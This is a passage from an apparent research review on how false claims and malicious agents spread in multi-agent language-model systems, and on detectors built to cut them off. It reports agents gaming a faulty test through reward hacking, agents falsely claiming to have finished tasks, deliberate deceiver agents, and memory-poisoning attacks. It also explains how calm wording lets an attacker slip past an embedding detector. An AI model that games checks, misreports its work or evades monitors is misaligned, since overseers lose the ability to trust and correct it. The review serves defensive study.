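A misinformed agent has a passage to cite, which might make it unusually persuasive. To test this, Becker and colleagues measured how often an uninformed agent that disagreed with another agent in one round held that agent's answer in the next. They computed this adoption rate separately for disagreements with the misinformed agent and with other uninformed agents.

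| Question set | Adopts the misinformed agent's answer | Adopts an uninformed agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 10–32% | 26–39% |
| ETHICS | 20–25% | 48–50% |
| WinoGrande | 18–28% | 44–71% |

The ranges cover the three models and the change from the first round to the second. In every combination of model and question set, the misinformed agent won a given disagreement less often than an uninformed agent did. From the second round to the third, there was no clear difference between the two.

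The misinformed agent stands out for how often it disagrees. Its answer differed from a colleague's in 50 to 93 per cent of pairs, against 7 to 39 per cent for an uninformed agent. Suppose a misinformed agent disagrees in 70 of 100 pairs and persuades the colleague in a quarter of those cases, while an uninformed agent disagrees in 15 and persuades the colleague in half. The misinformed agent then converts 17 or 18 colleagues and the uninformed agent 7 or 8, even though the uninformed agent is twice as likely to succeed in each disagreement. In the actual debates, agents switched to the misinformed agent's answer 0.17 to 0.53 times per debate and to an uninformed agent's 0.03 to 0.15 times.

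The adoption rates reflect more than persuasiveness. Becker and colleagues point out that an uninformed agent that disagrees usually has the right answer, which makes its case easier to accept. Some of the difference could also come from agents siding with the majority. An agent that disagrees with the misinformed agent will often have the other uninformed agent on its side, while one that disagrees with its uninformed colleague is more likely to have only the misinformed agent as an ally.

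Frequent disagreement is a useful warning sign that an agent may be malicious, but removing an agent for it is risky, because the only agent with the right answer in a mostly wrong group also disagrees with everybody.

### The advantage of speaking last

Agents in these debates spoke in the same order every round. Uninformed agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when it spoke last, 8 to 33 per cent when it spoke second, and 0 to 17 per cent when it spoke first.

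Part of this gap probably comes from which agents get counted. If the misinformed agent speaks first, the others see its answer before giving their own. Any agent it persuades immediately never appears as disagreeing, so the count includes only those that have already resisted it. If it speaks last, the others answer before reading its message, so the count also includes agents that are easily persuaded.

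Ju and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of all benign agents' answers that repeated the false fact at the end of the chat. Their results don't show a general advantage for the last speaker. For Vicuna, the share was 42 per cent when the altered agent spoke first and 31 per cent when it spoke last. For Gemma, the figures were 51 and 22 per cent. For Llama 3, the share was higher when the altered agent spoke last, rising from 38 to 49 per cent. For all three models, the share was highest when the speaking order was random.

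Speaking order can also distort an experiment. Becker and colleagues ran an additional set of debates in which the misinformed agent always spoke last. On CWQ, Llama-3.3 agents adopted its answer 60 percentage points more often than an uninformed agent's, which would suggest it was extremely persuasive. This advantage disappeared in the main debates, where the misinformed agent's speaking position varied.

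Under consensus, the last speaker also decides the group's answer. With one misinformed agent, voting was 7 to 13 points more accurate than consensus on ETHICS for all three models, and 6 points more accurate on WinoGrande for GPT-OSS-120B. With all three agents misinformed, consensus was about as accurate as voting or up to 9 points more accurate. Which rule is safer depends on how many agents are misinformed, and an operator seldom knows that number.

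### A one-sentence warning

The simplest remedy Becker and colleagues tried was to add one sentence to every agent's instructions. It warned that extra information given to participants "may be unreliable or incorrect" and told them to check it against their own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and question set, by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus.

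The warning helped less with one misinformed agent, because the two uninformed agents often outvoted it anyway. The gains were 6 to 10 points and appeared on WinoGrande and, for GPT-OSS-120B only, on ETHICS. When the passage was true or absent, the warning did not significantly lower accuracy under voting. But the measured changes ranged from −6 to +3 points, and with at most 148 questions per test, a small drop could have gone undetected.

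In a more elaborate remedy, a separate agent read the debate before the final vote and listed the claims that the question itself did not support. Its report changed 2 to 25 per cent of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and on ETHICS it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama-3.3 and 8 for GLM-4.7. The report probably came too late, since the agents had already stated their solutions. ARGUS, a defence tested on the MisinfoTask benchmark, instead corrects claims as they pass between agents.

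In 2024, Amayuelas and colleagues had already tried, with less success, warning the benign agents that an adversary might be trying to persuade them. This generally raised accuracy on the misconception questions but did not help every model, and they judged it insufficient. A warning about the passage can stop a misinformed agent from passing the false claim on to the others. A malicious agent would ignore such a warning, so in that case a warning can only make the other agents more careful.

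### From a misinformed agent to a deliberate deceiver

A misinformed agent is a weak stand-in for a malicious one. A malicious agent sticks to the false answer, like the fully stubborn agent in the opinion model, but a misinformed agent often fails to push it. Even with the verified passages, misinformed agents gave the intended wrong answer in the first round of only 30 to 64 per cent of debates, and other agents then persuaded some of them to drop it. On ETHICS, the share of misinformed agents holding the wrong answer fell from 53–64 per cent in the first round to 31–47 per cent in the third, while the share among uninformed agents rose from 16 per cent to 26–31 per cent.

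An agent that always votes for the wrong option lowers the group's accuracy even if it persuades no one. If the third agent in the dilution example votes this way, the majority is right only when both of the others are, so its accuracy falls from 77 to 64 per cent. With two such agents, the majority is always wrong.

The selection of passages exaggerates the harm that accidental misinformation does, but an attacker would also choose claims that work, so the verified passages are a better guide to attacks than to accidents. The finding about disagreement should also apply to deliberate attacks. An agent that defends a false answer in every round disagrees with every agent that has the right one, so it can convert several of them with ordinary arguments. The power of the last speaker under consensus applies fully, since it requires no persuasion. The low adoption rates may not apply, because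 a deceiver can answer objections and invent new evidence during the debate.

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate deceivers on harder problems. Three agents debated for five rounds, and the attacker's prompt told it to commit to a plausible wrong answer, argue for it briefly and express no doubt. For problems that all the benign agents had first answered correctly, the researchers counted how often at least one benign agent was wrong at the end. In a third condition, they kept the attacker but ran one benign agent on a different model, gpt-oss-120b.

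| Benign agents and problem set | No attacker | One attacker | One attacker, one benign agent replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| gpt-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| gpt-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

In the first two columns, the attacker runs on the same model as the benign agents, so it has no advantage in ability. These columns probably understate its effect, because three agents could make mistakes in the group without an attacker and only two in the attacked group. The last column probably overstates the benefit of the remedy, because its count includes the honest gpt-oss-120b agent, which seems to be better at math. Part of the improvement over Llama may therefore come from replacing a weak agent with a strong one.

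A stronger model does more damage when it is the attacker. On the mathematics problems, two Llama agents grouped with a malicious gpt-oss-120b ended at 22 per cent accuracy, compared with 42 per cent for three Llama agents without an attacker. When the gpt-oss-120b was honest, the benign agents in the group ended at 71 per cent. Adding a capable agent from another supplier can therefore greatly improve a group's accuracy, or greatly reduce it if an attacker controls that agent.

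The attack barely changed the gpt-4.1 agents' average accuracy on the mathematics problems, because it had two opposing effects that roughly cancelled out. In some debates, the attacker anchored the group on a wrong answer and kept it from recovering. In others, it stopped the benign agents from changing a correct answer to a wrong one, as they sometimes did when no attacker was present.

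## Larger networks and longer runs: how far false claims and bad behaviour travel

The debates described so far had a handful of agents, most of which read all the others' messages, and they usually ended within five rounds. In a larger network, a false claim must pass from neighbour to neighbour, and agents that keep memories can bring it back days later. Controlled experiments cover networks of six to 256 agents, but the evidence on agents left running for weeks is mostly observational.

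### Six agents in five shapes

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) arranged six GPT-4o-mini agents in five different graphs and made one agent an attacker. The attacker opened with a wrong answer and then invented plausible reasoning for it. Each agent took ten turns, the first before reading the others' answers. The test used 153 statements to judge true or false, 127 commonsense questions and 113 multi-step arithmetic problems. The table gives the five benign agents' accuracy, in per cent, on the first and tenth turns.

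| Graph | Facts | Commonsense | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5 → 84.2 | 64.9 → 65.4 | 86.6 → 83.7 |
| Circle | 93.9 → 78.2 | 63.9 → 61.4 | 87.1 → 83.9 |
| Tree | 93.9 → 75.0 | 63.2 → 57.5 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
| Star | 95.0 → 66.8 | 64.1 → 53.5 | 86.7 → 84.8 |
| Complete | 94.1 → 80.4 | 63.6 → 58.3 | 87.1 → 85.8 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that well-connected graphs are more vulnerable, but their results only partly support this. The complete graph has the most links, yet its agents ended up more accurate on facts than those in the circle, the tree and the star, and they did best of all on arithmetic.

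The attacker's position explains the ranking better. For each graph, the paper gives the attacker's centrality score, which is high when an agent's neighbours are themselves well connected. The published scores exactly match those calculated from the definition for an agent at the end of a six-agent chain (0.232), the root of the tree (0.512), and the hub of a star whose outer agents also form a ring (0.544). The attacker therefore seems to have had the most remote position in the chain and the most central one in the star.

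The rank correlation between this score and final accuracy was −0.90 on both facts and commonsense questions (−1 would be a perfect reverse order) and 0.10 on arithmetic. The negative correlations mean that accuracy was lower where the attacker was more central, as one would expect, although Yu and colleagues treat the negative sign as a failure of the measure. Five graphs are a small sample, but the pattern agrees with Abedini and colleagues' results on the attacker's position. The chain's good result may be due as much to the attacker's remote position as to the chain's shape.

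The loss of accuracy also depended on the kind of content. Averaged over the five graphs, agents lost 18.2 per cent of their initial accuracy on facts, 7.4 per cent on commonsense and 3.2 per cent on arithmetic. An agent can redo an arithmetic problem line by line, but without a search tool it can check a statement of fact only against what its model learned in training.

Prejudice hardly spread. When the attacker argued for stereotypes, the benign agents still identified them as biased at least 99.6 per cent of the time. On the complete graph, the attacker itself sometimes conceded, and its accuracy rose from 4.7 to 22.8 per cent. In a separate test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, five malicious agents produced harmful text with an average toxicity score of 0.92, while the one benign agent among them scored 0.10. Developers train models to refuse such content, but an ordinary false fact looks like any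 other claim.

### Why more links speed up spread

When all agents write at the same time, a claim that starts at one end of a six-agent chain takes five rounds of reading to reach the other end, whereas on a complete graph every other agent reads it in the first round.

With more links, an agent can also hear the same claim from more neighbours. Suppose each neighbour that states the claim has a 10 per cent chance per round of persuading the agent, independently of the others. With two such neighbours, the most that a chain allows, the agent's chance of being persuaded in a round is 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent. With five, which is possible on a complete graph of six agents, it is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent.

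But links also carry correct answers. On the complete graph, a benign agent reads one attacker and four benign colleagues, while the attacker's neighbour on the chain reads the attacker and one colleague. If agents tend to follow the majority of what they read, a dense graph protects them against one attacker but exposes them all at once when there are several. The arithmetic results fit this account. With one attacker, the complete graph was the most accurate of the five graphs. With five attackers, its accuracy fell to 44 per cent, from 89 per cent with none. The chain was the most accurate at five of the six attacker counts that Yu and colleagues tried.

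Adding benign agents had mixed effects. On facts, accuracy in the tree network rose from 78 to 84 per cent as the group grew, then fell to 83 per cent. In the star network, it fell from 75 to 71 per cent when the number of benign agents rose from seven to nine. This drop is consistent with Abedini and colleagues' finding that extra members help least against an attacker at the hub.

### Up to eighty agents

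*G-Safeguard* introduces a detector, but Wang and colleagues also ran their attacks without it, which shows how far false claims spread unchecked. The table gives the percentage of agents that were wrong or malicious on commonsense questions, before any discussion and after three rounds. The random graph links agents at random.

| Language model | Chain | Tree | Star | Random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
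| GPT-4o-mini | 29 → 46 | 29 → 45 | 29 → 49 | 29 → 54 |
| GPT-4o | 22 → 34 | 19 → 34 | 29 → 41 | 20 → 44 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27 → 52 | 34 → 56 | 32 → 56 | 26 → 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26 → 50 | 29 → 43 | 26 → 57 | 27 → 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 → 55 | 25 → 63 | 25 → 74 | 24 → 76 |

The average rise was about 22 percentage points in chains, 21 in trees, 27 in stars and 29 in random graphs. The choice of language model made a bigger difference. Averaged over the four graphs, the rise was 16 points for GPT-4o and 43 for DeepSeek-V3. Comparing GPT-4o-mini in a chain (46 per cent) with DeepSeek-V3 in a random graph (76 per cent) therefore exaggerates the effect of the graph, because DeepSeek-V3 already reached 55 per cent in a chain. On arithmetic, however, DeepSeek-V3 agents in random graphs became slightly more accurate under attack, with errors falling from 9.2 to 7.9 per cent.

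The two studies disagree about chains. With GPT-4o-mini and commonsense questions from the same collection, Yu and colleagues found no loss over ten turns, while Wang and colleagues found a loss of 17 points in three rounds. The difference may come from details of the setup, which can matter more than the shape of the graph. Agents in Wang and colleagues' chains took turns within rounds, which may have sped up the spread, and the studies may also differ in how many attackers they used and where they placed them.

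Wang and colleagues then tried larger systems:

| Agents | Wrong or malicious at the start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 25.9% |
| 35 | 0% | 26.7% |
| 50 | 0% | 23.0% |
| 65 | 9.6% | 50.8% |
| 80 | 0.3% | 22.8% |

The 65-agent system had the most alarming result, but almost a tenth of its agents were wrong before they had read any messages, so something other than size probably set this run apart. Among the other four systems, one was four times as large as another but ended with a similar share of wrong agents. In every system, the share was still rising in the third round, by 5 percentage points with 80 agents and 8 with 50, so these runs do not show where the spread would have stopped.

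All the language models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may know more of the answers and resist false claims better, as GPT-4o did compared with GPT-3.5 in the debates of Amayuelas and colleagues, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The finding that the attacker's position matters is more likely to hold, because it depends on which agents read each other's messages.

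### Copied cheating in networks of 256 agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports on the largest controlled networks, through which reward hacking spread. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six recent models and registered the designs and predictions in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents in total, counting each agent once for every round in which it submitted work. Almost half of that total comes from the network experiment.

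Each agent had to write a program, but one test in the visible test file expected a wrong result, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit a correct program that failed it. Agents that cheated wrote code that returned the wrong result the test expected.

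In the network experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents running on gpt-5.6-luna. Every agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. On the first of two programming problems, when the planted honest agents were silent, 11 per cent of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat and 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

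The agents copied a behaviour, which does not show that they came to believe a false claim. An agent can copy the cheat while knowing that the test is wrong. Its neighbour's code gives it a working method and evidence that others use it. An agent would weigh a false claim about Saturn's day against what it already knows about Saturn, so the 44 per cent figure is weak evidence of how many agents would accept such a claim.

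The cheating also depended heavily on the problem. On the second problem, no agent cheated in any of 3,055 submissions, a third of the experiment's total, even with a planted cheater in the network. On the first problem, copying was not the only cause of cheating. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those that saw an empty record, so some of the rise in the networks may come from agents noticing that honest work fails.

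Vaid also compared two ways of linking the agents. In the clustered networks, an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, as on a grid of triangles, and 6 + 12 + 18 = 36 agents were within three links of the planted cheater. In the random networks, neighbours seldom shared a link, so as many as 6 + 30 + 150 = 186 agents could be within three links. Cheating reached 34 per cent of agents in the random networks and 26 per cent in the clustered ones, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. The gap may also be modest because some agents began cheating without a cheating neighbour, so the behaviour had many starting points.

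The best evidence that exposure causes cheating comes from the smaller experiments. Vaid gave agents a record of teammates' work and varied only how many cheats it marked as accepted. Raising that number from zero to one increased the share of agents that cheated from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record showed an accepted cheat.

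A second randomized experiment found a much weaker effect of peers. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested 420 teams on seven models. Each team had three agents under study and a fourth that stayed silent, behaved honestly or cheated. Cheating rates were 63 per cent with a silent peer, 56 per cent with an honest one and 66 per cent with a deviant one. Most of the models had little room to change. The two Claude models never cheated, while Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated almost every time, and GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the team chat in which the peer posted. DeepSeek V4 Pro did change, with a cheating rate of 45 per cent alongside an honest peer and 98 per cent alongside a deviant one. Peers can therefore have a large effect, but only on some models and on tasks where the models' behaviour isn't already settled.

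In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated. Withholding bad messages may therefore work better than marking them, although Vaid did not test removal. Warnings from honest agents worked better than the reviewer's rejections. In the networks, they held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them. In teams where one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

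Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. When the record for the new problem was empty, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. The rate fell from 70 to 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's short notes, so this kind of handover removed most of the effect, at least the first time.

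### Agents left running for weeks

Agents that run for days write a lot to memory, and harmful material can survive there. *Bad Memory* (2026) planted malicious instructions in the files that two agent systems use to store rules and knowledge between sessions. Some agents that refused an instruction still left it in the file, where a later session or a weaker model could act on it. Others deleted it or added a security rule. In some cases, an agent moved the instruction to a more trusted location.

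A news report, Techno-Science's *Ces agents IA repèrent le piège… puis tombent quand même dedans* (2026), describes a longer test in which researchers ran eight simulated worlds for 16 days, each with ten agents that could use tools, write to one another and store memories. The researchers attacked the worlds with hidden malicious instructions, false information and access to other agents' private memories. No world withstood all three kinds of attack. Some agents recognised the malicious content and warned their neighbours, but then kept interacting with it. In one case, agents saved a malicious web address and visited it again about 46 hours later.

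In every world that received false information, some agents acted on it or published it before checking it, and could then pass it on as fact. Techno-Science names neither the researchers nor their paper and gives no rates, so the share of agents could be one in ten or nine in ten. The researchers also designed the worlds to expose weaknesses. Even so, one case shows that an attack can outlast a check made just after it. A defence that reads only the current round's messages would have found nothing for most of those 46 hours.

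*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents using real tools instead of a simulated world. The agents ran for two weeks on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging channels, memory and tools. Four used Kimi K2.5 and shared one chat server, and two used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. The agents had email accounts, could run any command on their own virtual machines and could rewrite their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers talked to them, some making ordinary requests and others trying to break them.

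In some of the eleven case studies, agents passed unsafe practices or libellous claims to one another. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task that it had not finished, so honest agents in such a group can spread false claims about their own work. Other attacks failed, including one that broadcast a malicious instruction to the agents. In one case, agents coordinated over a suspicious request.

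Shapira and colleagues looked for single examples, which can prove that a weakness exists but cannot show how common it is. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely worked on their own even when told to. Apparent spread from one agent to another may therefore have depended on a person prompting each step.

### Public platforms and the question of cause

The largest groups of agents are on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum meant only for AI agents. It opened in January 2026, according to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). By 2 February it had reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), which warns readers to interpret its data cautiously.

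Harmful content is easy to find on Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies 74 classes of malicious activity and profiles two spam campaigns. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a study that classed 27 per cent of 44,000 posts as harmful. It also cites Williams and Ferdinand, who found that almost all active agents became connected within a day but seldom replied to one another, which suggests that they mostly broadcast.

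Attention is very uneven. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* cites a study in which the top tenth of posts received 96.6 per cent of all upvotes. A few posts therefore have something like the reach of a hub, but agents that see a false claim may not accept it. An agent that posts a lot but reads little may see few false claims and accept even fewer. Neither connections nor upvotes show what an agent believed before and after seeing a claim.

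A record of who posted what, and when, shows where a claim appeared and in what order, but not whether later agents posted it because they had read it. Suppose 100 agents run on the same language model, which gets a certain question wrong 30 per cent of the time. About 30 of them would post the same false answer without any contact, and if they posted over several days, the answer would seem to have spread from agent to agent. Agents may also post the same false claim because they read the same web page.

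People may also cause some of the behaviour seen on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Whoever hijacked an agent could then decide what it posted.

Controlled simulations rule out some of these explanations. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* ran five worlds of ten agents each, with the same roles and starting conditions, and changed only the language model. A difference between two worlds could come from the models or from chance, because small early events can change the course of a long run. Running each world several times would help separate the two causes.

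To show that a message changed an agent's answer, researchers have to control which agents receive the message. Chataigner and colleagues run each case with and without the injected message, and Vaid altered one entry in a shared record. Moltbook's operator could hide a post from a random half of the agents and compare what the two halves wrote afterwards.

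## How embedding-based detectors work and how they score in their own tests

Embedding-based detectors work while the conversation is running, scoring the agents after each round and cutting off the most suspicious ones. G-Safeguard set this pattern in 2025. Its successors also embed, score and cut off agents, but change how the detector learns what is suspicious. In their developers' tests, the best of them rank nearly all attackers as more suspicious than nearly all benign agents. Those tests use attackers that are numerous and rather easy to recognise, so the scores probably overstate how well the detectors work.

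### G-Safeguard step by step

Wang and colleagues recorded conversations in which they knew which agents were attackers, then used them to train G-Safeguard to distinguish attackers from the other agents.

At the end of a round, the detector builds a graph with a vector on every agent and every link. A small ready-made embedding model turns everything agent i has written so far into a vector h_i. For the link from agent j to agent i, the detector embeds each message j has sent i and merges the results into one vector e_ji, ignoring the order of the messages.

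A graph neural network then updates each agent's vector using its neighbours' vectors:

h_i(new) = COMB( h_i , AGGR{ ψ(h_j, e_ji) for every j that sends to i } )

The function ψ combines a sender's vector with the link's vector, AGGR pools the results over all senders (for instance, by averaging), and COMB merges the pooled vector with the agent's own. One update adds information from the agent's direct neighbours, and a second adds information from their neighbours. Whether an agent's text counts as suspicious therefore depends on the conversation around it.

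The detector reduces the final vector to a single number with a learned function f and converts that into an attack probability:

p_i = σ( f(h_i) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

During training, each agent has a label y_i, which is 1 for an attacker and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the learned functions to make this penalty small on average:

penalty = −y_i log p_i − (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)

An attacker given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, while one given 0.1 adds 2.30, so the penalty is large when the detector confidently misses an attacker.

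In the last step, G-Safeguard removes every flagged agent's outgoing links for the next round. The other agents don't receive a flagged agent's messages, though it can still read theirs.

The planets example can show a simplified version of the calculation. Suppose each embedding had only one entry, which was high for insistent wording, and training had produced the rule z = 6 × own value − 4 × senders' average − 2. (Real entries have no such clear meaning.) On the complete graph, the four agents would score as follows after round 1.

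| Agent | Own value | Average of its senders | z | Attack probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Jupiter) | 0.2 | 0.43 | −2.5 | 0.07 |
| 2 (Jupiter) | 0.3 | 0.40 | −1.8 | 0.14 |
| 3 (Neptune) | 0.1 | 0.47 | −3.3 | 0.04 |
| 4 (Saturn) | 0.9 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 0.93 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector removes agent 4's outgoing links. Agent 2 never reads about the spacecraft and keeps its answer, and Jupiter wins the vote. The detector misses agent 3's honest mistake because agent 3 words it calmly. If agent 4 had made the same claim as calmly as agent 2 writes, with a value of 0.3, its attack probability would have been 0.27 and the detector would not have blocked the claim.

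### What G-Safeguard achieved

Wang and colleagues trained the detector on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents and applied it to groups running on five language models. The table gives the percentage of agents that were wrong or malicious, with the undefended runs in the first column of figures.

| Language model, graph and attack | Before discussion | Three rounds, no defence | Three rounds, G-Safeguard |
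|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, random graph, false claims on commonsense questions | 24 | 76 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini, star, false claims on commonsense questions | 29 | 49 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chain, false claims on general knowledge | 19 | 44 | 19 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tree, tool attack | 4 | 48 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, chain, memory attack | 11 | 51 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chain, tool attack | 50 | 70 | 61 |
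| Claude 3.5 Haiku, chain, tool attack | 6 | 21 | 29 |

Against false claims, G-Safeguard often kept the error rate close to its starting level. It can hardly lower the rate further, because cutting links between agents doesn't correct their own mistakes. On commonsense questions, the error rate averaged 18 points lower with G-Safeguard than without it in chains and trees, and 25 points lower in stars and random graphs, where false claims did more damage without a defense. On arithmetic, false claims did little damage even without a defense.

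Tool attacks gave the worst results. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the defended groups did worse than the undefended ones in all four graphs, by 3 to 8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The detector may have cut off benign agents whose refusals would have helped the others resist, though Wang and colleagues don't examine this. For DeepSeek-V3 in a chain, the defended rate is 43 per cent in their main results, the same as without a defence, but 51 per cent in their round-by-round results.

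The detector, trained on groups of eight agents, also worked well on larger groups. With it, the rate after three rounds was zero with 20 agents, 12 per cent with 65 and 2 per cent with 80, compared with 26, 51 and 23 per cent without a defence.

Wang and colleagues compare G-Safeguard only with having no defence. They report that it recognised attackers with more than 80 per cent accuracy in groups with assigned roles, but they give no false-positive rate. If accuracy means the share of agents labelled correctly, 80 per cent is a low score, because a detector that never flagged anyone would reach 87.5 per cent in a group of eight with one attacker.

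### Learning without labelled attacks

Operators seldom have labelled examples of attackers, and a detector trained on one kind of attack may miss another. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained their detector, *BlindGuard*, using only attack-free conversations and created the suspicious examples artificially.

BlindGuard represents each agent with three vectors: the embedding x_i of its own message, the average of its neighbours' embeddings, and the average over the whole group. A small neural network g turns the three, joined end to end, into one vector z_i. The group average is meant to help when several attackers are neighbours and so look normal compared with their neighbours.

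To make a fake attacker, the researchers take a benign agent's embedding and push it in a random direction:

x_fake = x + α |x| · (random direction of length 1)

They set α to 0.8. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so the fake has a cosine similarity of about 1/√(1 + 0.8²) = 0.78 with the original, or a cosine distance of 0.22. Training then pulls the vectors of benign agents together and pushes the fakes away from them. When the detector is in use, an agent's suspicion score is its average dissimilarity from the group:

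s_i = −(1/N) Σ_j cos(z_i, z_j)

The fakes therefore determine which deviations the detector learns to notice. On commonsense questions in random graphs, AUROC was 0.75 with α at 0.8 but fell to 0.52, about chance, with α at 0.03, which puts the fakes very close to the benign messages. The random push that creates a fake also has no meaning, unlike the specific difference between a true claim about Saturn and a false one.

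Much of BlindGuard's performance seems to come from the attackers' messages already lying apart from the rest in embedding space before any training. Miao and colleagues also computed the same suspicion score directly from the raw embeddings. Against memory attacks on commonsense questions, the raw embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.75, depending on the graph, and BlindGuard reached 0.73 to 0.76. Against false claims introduced through the prompt, training helped a lot in chains and stars but not in random graphs, where the raw embeddings scored 0.78 and BlindGuard 0.75.

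The detector adds little running time because generating the agents' messages takes far longer than embedding them. Three rounds of conversation took 0.56 minutes with the detector and 0.53 minutes without it.

### Reconstruction and word-level scores

GUARDIAN instead compresses a graph of the conversation as it develops, rebuilds the graph from the compressed version, and treats the agents it rebuilds badly as suspicious. Such methods rely on the idea that compression keeps common patterns and loses rare ones. Like BlindGuard, GUARDIAN needs no labelled attacks, but it assumes that the rare pattern is the malicious one, which fails when the unusual agent is an honest dissenter.

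Neither the paper by Miao and colleagues nor the one on the next detector, XG-Guard, includes a comparison with GUARDIAN. Both papers test DOMINANT, an older reconstruction method for graphs in general, which did well against tool attacks but very badly against some false claims. This failure only hints that reconstruction needs more than the text of a single round, because DOMINANT was not built for conversations between agents and processes one graph at a time.

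Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, address a different weakness. One embedding for a whole message can blur a few suspicious words in an otherwise ordinary text. Their detector, XG-Guard, therefore also embeds every token. It averages the agents' vectors into a "theme" for the conversation, once at sentence level and once at token level, and measures how far each agent is from each theme. After standardising the two scores, it combines them:

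total = sentence score + C × token score

C is the covariance between the two sets of scores. It is positive when they tend to rise and fall together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls, in which case a higher token score lowers an agent's total. If an agent has a sentence score of 1.5 and a token score of 2, its total is 3.1 when C is 0.8 and 0.5 when C is −0.5. Using the sentence scores to decide whether token scores add or subtract could be a weakness against an attacker whose whole message looks ordinary, but weighting by C proved essential in the tests. With a plain average of the two scores, AUROC on tool attacks fell from about 0.99 to 0.48, well below the 0.91 that the sentence scores reached alone.

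XG-Guard also trains without attacks. For its suspicious examples, it compares an agent with the theme of a different conversation. This teaches it to notice off-topic messages, but a false claim can be on topic, such as one about the length of Saturn's day in a discussion of planets.

Pan and colleagues tested the detectors side by side on GPT-4o-mini agents. The table gives the range of AUROC over a chain, a tree, a star and a random graph.

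| Attack | G-Safeguard (labelled attacks) | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | DOMINANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, commonsense | 0.98–1.00 | 0.75–0.84 | 0.87–0.91 | 0.44–0.47 |
| False claims, general knowledge | 0.98–1.00 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.55–0.60 |
| False claims, arithmetic | 0.98–0.99 | 0.56–0.74 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.67–0.69 |
| Tool attack | 0.98–1.00 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.86–0.90 |
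| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 0.98–1.00 | 0.76–0.87 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.64–0.67 |
| Memory attack, commonsense | 0.95–0.96 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.27–0.33 |

XG-Guard scores nearly as well as G-Safeguard, even though it was trained without examples of attacks. Its scores are lowest for false claims on commonsense questions, where it scores below 0.90 on two of the four graphs, although Pan and colleagues say it exceeds 0.90 everywhere.

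A higher AUROC did not always mean that fewer agents ended up wrong or malicious. On commonsense questions in random graphs, BlindGuard had an AUROC of 0.75 and XG-Guard 0.91, but with either detector 25 per cent of agents ended up wrong or malicious, compared with 38 per cent with no defence. On arithmetic questions in star graphs, XG-Guard had a much higher AUROC than BlindGuard (0.97 against 0.71), but slightly more agents ended up wrong or malicious.

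A fall in attack success does not prove that the detector found the attacker, because cutting off a benign agent can also stop a false answer from spreading. Miao and colleagues describe a star-shaped network in which an outer agent was the attacker and its false answer reached the hub. BlindGuard wrongly flagged the benign hub, and cutting the hub's links kept the false answer from reaching the other agents.

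### What the attackers in these tests look like

All three papers use nearly the same attacks, since Miao and colleagues and Pan and colleagues reused Wang and colleagues' design. The papers also share several authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than matching results from three independent tests would be.

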